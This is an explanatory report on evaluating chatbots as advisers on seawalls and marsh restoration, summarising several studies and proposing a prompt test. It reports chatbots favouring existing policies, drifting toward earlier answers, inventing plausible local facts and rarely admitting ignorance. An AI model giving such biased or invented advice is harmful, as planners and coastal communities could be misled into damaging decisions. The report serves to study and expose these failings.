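Restoring lost habitat elsewhere may be expensive. Paxton and colleagues cite an average cost of $1.6 million per hectare for marine restoration. At that price, replacing the 40 hectares of marsh in the earlier invented example would cost $64 million, compared with the $25 million the example assigned to lost habitat. The average covers many types of habitat, and a marsh may cost much less to restore than a coral reef, so a planner would need a local estimate.

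Fiji is now trying a different approach, nature-based seawalls. The Adaptation Fund's *Strengthening the Adaptive Capacity of Coastal Communities of Fiji to Climate Change* lists a $5.7 million project for them that started in May 2026 and should finish in November 2031. It is too early to tell whether these walls will avoid the problems in Karoko and Korotasere.

### What a reviewer needs to know about the site

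A reviewer can't judge a proposed wall from its height and cost alone. A University of Hawai‘i Sea Grant guide to protecting atoll shores (2013) has a chapter on choosing protection that suits the physical environment. The field studies point to five local facts that a reviewer should know before accepting a wall.

| Local fact | Questions to ask | Possible harm if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment sources | Where does the sand or mud come from, and would the wall block it? | The beach or marsh shrinks, here or farther along the coast |
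| Habitat | What lives on the site, and how much of it would the wall cover? | The score gives the lost habitat a value of zero |
| Neighbouring shores | What lies beyond each end, and which way does sand move? | Erosion shifts to the neighbours, who may also get more floodwater |
| Drainage | Where does rainwater collect, and can it flow out at high tide? | The wall holds water inside the town |
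| Room for inland movement | What lies behind the marsh or beach, and how far could it move? | The rising sea drowns the habitat against the wall |

A surveyor could, in a day or so, compare the height of the planned drains with that of the lowest ground behind the wall. Sand movement takes longer to establish, because a beach that grows in one season may shrink in the next. Old aerial photographs help, but only if they cover enough years.

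A single site visit can also mislead. On Tarawa, sea level rises during El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years, and westerly storms drive waves into the lagoon. In February 2005, two such storms stripped sand from beaches and damaged homes. A reviewer who visited in a calm year could easily underestimate the erosion unless residents described the damage from those storms.

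## Tests of chatbots as advisers on coastal planning

A chatbot can list within seconds most of the harms from seawalls found in the field studies, including narrower beaches, erosion at the ends of the wall and drowned marshes. A planner also needs to know which of these will happen on a particular shore, but most published tests measure only general knowledge. Official advice against using language models for safety decisions concerns operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, so it does not cover a council asking a chatbot whether to build a seawall.

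### Eight questions for three chatbots

The most direct test comes from the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center. In *AI-driven insights on coastal management*, Dillon, Provost and Tritinger (2026) drew up 52 questions from the literature and kept eight, each on a different theme. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Bing Copilot the eight questions in order, in a single conversation with each. Three coastal engineers scored every answer 1, 3 or 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and depth.

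| Average score out of 5 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Engineer 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Engineer 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| All three | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Copilot scored highest overall, but the first engineer ranked it last. It led Gemini by 0.1, while two of the engineers' scores for ChatGPT differed by 0.9, so the ranking is weak evidence about which chatbot was best. The chatbots scored highest for clarity and relevance and lowest for depth and completeness. A planner can easily miss a gap in an answer that reads well.

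Dillon and colleagues had hoped that the engineers would agree on at least 80% of scores. Of the 15 combinations of chatbot and criterion, only one reached that level (ChatGPT's accuracy, at 83%). On ChatGPT's relevance they agreed 25% of the time, less than the one-third expected if they had picked among three scores at random. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the chatbots gave each of the three engineers slightly different answers to the same questions.

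Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from one profession are too few for statistical significance, and they describe their findings as qualitative. An ecologist might have rated the same answers quite differently. Newer models have also replaced the ones the study tested, and they may not share some of the faults, such as Gemini cutting its answers short.

They also stress that chatbots can't read research behind paywalls, but they didn't test how much access would improve the answers. For a general question about seawalls, the loss may be modest because some good reviews are free to read. For a particular shore, the document that matters may be a survey of sand movement that the council commissioned but never published, which would be unavailable to a better model too.

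They propose a review cycle in which a team of scientists, engineers and policymakers uses chatbots to summarise literature and suggest scenarios. People then check the chatbots' output and the team's ideas against local conditions before anyone decides. Afterwards, the managers publish the results and use them to update their assumptions and the AI. The cycle is theoretical and does not specify what the checkers should compare the output with.

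### How the conversation changes the advice

The chatbots tended to reuse ideas from earlier in the conversation, a tendency Dillon and colleagues call response drift. The second question was about the role of habitats such as mangroves and wetlands in coastal protection. Once a chatbot had described these natural defences favourably, its later answers often returned to them without reconsidering their drawbacks.

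The eighth question asked how habitat restoration and managed retreat compare with traditional engineering. It was the closest to a choice between a marsh and a seawall, and it received the lowest scores. The question may have been harder, or the chatbot's seven earlier answers may have narrowed its answer to this one. Asking the question again in a fresh conversation would have helped to separate the two explanations, and a planner can do the same in a minute.

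A more detailed prompt can introduce bias. The engineers' scores varied widely for a question about how well current measures prevent erosion and protect biodiversity. Dillon and colleagues suggest also asking for examples of natural infrastructure programmes that achieve both goals, such as Engineering With Nature, which funded their study. The answer would be more focused, but the new wording assumes that those programmes worked.

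Chatbots also tend to favour existing policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports a study by Seth Wynes and colleagues, who gave several language models trade-offs between cutting emissions and goals such as protecting biodiversity. They wrote more than one version of each trade-off, so that each option was the existing policy in one of them. On average, the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing policy than changing it, and the bias persists in the most recent models.

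The same bias could easily affect advice on coastal defences, which the study didn't cover. A council may get support for a seawall because it described the wall as its adopted plan, or for a marsh because it spent half an hour asking about wetlands, though neither has any bearing on which defence suits the shore. A planner can check for this by describing the wall as the current plan in one conversation and the marsh as the current plan in another.

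### Comparisons with human assessments

Wilby, in *Evaluating the Potential of ChatGPT to Support Climate Risk and Adaptation Assessment*, asked ChatGPT about adaptation in the United Kingdom as a whole, in education in Bangladesh and in vulnerable communities in Ghana. He repeated the queries to check whether the answers were consistent, and found the early results promising when compared with published information and expert insight. He suggests that ChatGPT could help with a first survey of climate risks, possible measures, their costs and potential maladaptation. Such a survey can be useful even if some items don't apply, because experts will review the list, but a recommendation to build a particular wall has to meet a higher standard.

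Wilby compared ChatGPT's results with the experience of researchers and practitioners in a talk at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. According to IIASA's *Can ChatGPT do my climate job?* (2025), one of his main conclusions was that users need a set of answers to each question, much as climate scientists use a set of projections. If a chatbot mentions the loss of sand supply in 70% of its answers, a planner who asks once has a 30% chance of not seeing it, and one who asks five times has about a 0.2% chance (0.3^5). Asking again won't reveal something the chatbot has no information about, such as a blocked culvert behind a proposed wall.

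Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, used GPT-4 for a more structured task. They asked it to score climate and sustainability policies that American local governments were considering. There were 11 criteria, nine for quality of life and one each for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. A standard method called TOPSIS then turned the scores into a ranking. It imagines an ideal option with the best score on every criterion and a worst option with the lowest, and gives each real policy a value between 0 and 1:

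closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

A policy six units from the worst option and three from the ideal has a closeness of 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67.

GPT-4's ranking roughly matched one that Bina and colleagues produced from human scores. The scorers, mostly students with a few faculty members, had received background information on the policies but were not experts. The match suggests that GPT-4 can reproduce what informed people think, but GPT-4 and the scorers could be wrong about the same things.

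A ranking can also hide a serious error in one score. If a seawall should score 8 out of 10 on each of ten criteria and 2 on habitat, its simple average is about 7.5. A model that wrongly gives it 8 on habitat would raise the average only to 8, and the seawall might keep its place in the ranking. A planner should therefore check the individual scores, especially those for harm that would be hard to reverse.

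Bina and colleagues propose the scores only as a starting point for public discussion, which is reasonable for a town that can't afford to build such a model from scratch. They think specialists or a careful literature review should settle technical matters such as cost and degree of protection, which heavily influence the choice between a seawall and a marsh.

### What happens when a chatbot gets local data

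*EcoScapes* (Röhn, Gourmelon and Christlein, December 2025) tested whether local data improve a chatbot's advice to towns. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT that could consult the IPCC's main climate report, and compared its advice with and without a local report that other AI models had written from satellite images of the town's buildings, green space, water and soil moisture. An evaluator scored the advice from 0 to 5 for usability, correctness and relevance.

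Without the satellite report, the chatbot proposed flood barriers that didn't suit Roßtal, a German community of about 10,000 people. The report made its advice more relevant and usable there, but made it worse in Erlangen, a city of more than 100,000. The chatbot already had information about the river Regnitz from its training, whereas some of the satellite reports left out the city's rivers.

The images were too coarse to distinguish some roads from railways, yet the software reported vehicles in them. The software also used only images with less than 1% cloud cover, which could make a place look drier than it usually is. A report based on such images could easily miss a stream that runs only in wet months, and a planner might then accept a wall with no outlet for the stream.

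The experiment can't show how often satellite reports would help, because it covered only two inland towns and the evaluator knew which system had produced each text. But it suggests that a chatbot's performance in a well-known place is a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere. Journalists and engineers have written about Miami's proposed floodwall for years, so a chatbot could sound well informed about the city yet have almost no information about a village 50 km away.

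A tool for a single region can include more local material. *COAST-AId* (Dal Barco, Casartelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a customised language model that ranks climate risks on the Veneto coast of Italy. Local stakeholders and experts helped evaluate it. The conference abstract calls the model's outputs relevant but gives no scores, so readers can't compare it with an ordinary chatbot.

### The missing test

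No one seems to have published a test in which a 2026 model had to choose between a seawall and nature-based protection for a real site. The nearest equivalent concerns farmland damaged by salt. In *Integrating Domain Adaptation and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Saline-Alkali Land Reclamation Planning* (2026), 31 experts from 22 institutes compared plans for restoring land in 12 regions, with three possible budgets for each region. The plans came from GPT-5, two other general models and a specialised system that looks up relevant documents, and the experts did not know which had written each plan. They scored the measures, cost estimates and projected outcomes separately.

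That design would work well for coasts. Experts could compare anonymous plans for a dozen real shores, including some where a wall is the better choice, so that a model couldn't do well by always recommending a marsh. The land study also compared two models with and without the retrieved documents, on a smaller scale. A similar comparison for coasts could show whether bad advice came from missing data or poor use of the available data.

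### A prompt for telling the two kinds of knowledge apart

Until someone runs such a test, a reviewer can do a small one. The prompt below describes an invented site.

> A town has 600 metres of muddy shore with a marsh 40 metres wide. Behind the marsh are 200 metres of open pasture. The ground rises one metre for every 100 metres inland. Assume the sea will rise 50 cm and the marsh will gain no height. Should the town build a vertical seawall, or restore the marsh and put a levee behind it? List every local fact your answer relies on, where you got each one, and what else you need to know.

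The reviewer then starts a new conversation and replaces the pasture with a main road that the town can't move. As in the earlier example of coastal squeeze, the marsh can move 50 metres inland over the pasture if the levee is far enough back, but it drowns against the road. The chatbot's reasoning should therefore change, although its recommendation may stay the same because the town might have other reasons to prefer one defence. A chatbot that praises the marsh in the same terms in both conversations is probably reciting general knowledge.

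A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the reviewer should run each version about ten times. If the chatbot recommends the marsh nine times in the pasture version and twice in the road version, the changed fact probably affected its answer. If it recommends the marsh six times in one and five in the other, there is no evidence that the change had an effect.

The reviewer can also sort the individual statements in an answer.

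| Statement in the answer | What it is | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Seawalls can cause erosion on neighbouring shores | General knowledge | Find out whether it applies here |
| The marsh could move 50 metres inland | A conclusion from the facts supplied | Check the arithmetic |
| Sediment here moves north, so the northern shore will erode | Invented, since the prompt says nothing about sediment | Reject it |
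| The town needs to know where rainwater collects | A gap in the information | Get a drainage survey |

The third statement is the most dangerous because it sounds like local expertise. *S2SServiceBench* (2026), a set of tests for advice based on forecasts for weeks to months ahead, scores how well advice fits its setting, giving 0 to a "fully generic template" and 5 to several concrete measures tailored to the place or the people. This helps spot boilerplate, but the invented claim about sediment would also raise the score, so a reviewer still has to check whether the tailored details are true.

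For a real site, the reviewer would name the place, supply the local facts that the field studies point to, and trace any further claim to its source. The reviewer should also ask what else the chatbot needs to know, because it may not say so unprompted. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that chatbots rarely admitted they didn't know an answer when the Open Data Institute tested them with more than 22,000 prompts about British public services.

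Some local facts can be learned only by running a simulation. *A Model-Agnostic Physics-Guided Adapter for Few-Shot Transfer of Coastal Flood Prediction Models* (2026) uses simulations of the Abu Dhabi coast in which protecting part of the shore could cause flooding elsewhere, as it did in the San Francisco Bay study. Distance from the protected stretch wasn't enough to predict which places the protection would affect. A chatbot can correctly warn that a wall may flood neighbouring areas, but it would need results from a simulation like this to say which ones.

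A reviewer may not know that a chatbot contributed to a proposal. In England, the Planning Inspectorate, which examines major infrastructure projects, updated its guidance on AI use in September 2026. Haycock (2026) reports in *AI In Planning Casework* that people who use AI in their evidence must now explain how they used it, identify the passages concerned, say what checks they made and take responsibility for accuracy. They no longer have to name the tool, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a passage about a seawall came from a current model or from one as old as those Dillon and colleagues tested. The requirements Haycock lists don't include the prompt, which a reviewer would need in order to repeat the question with one fact changed.
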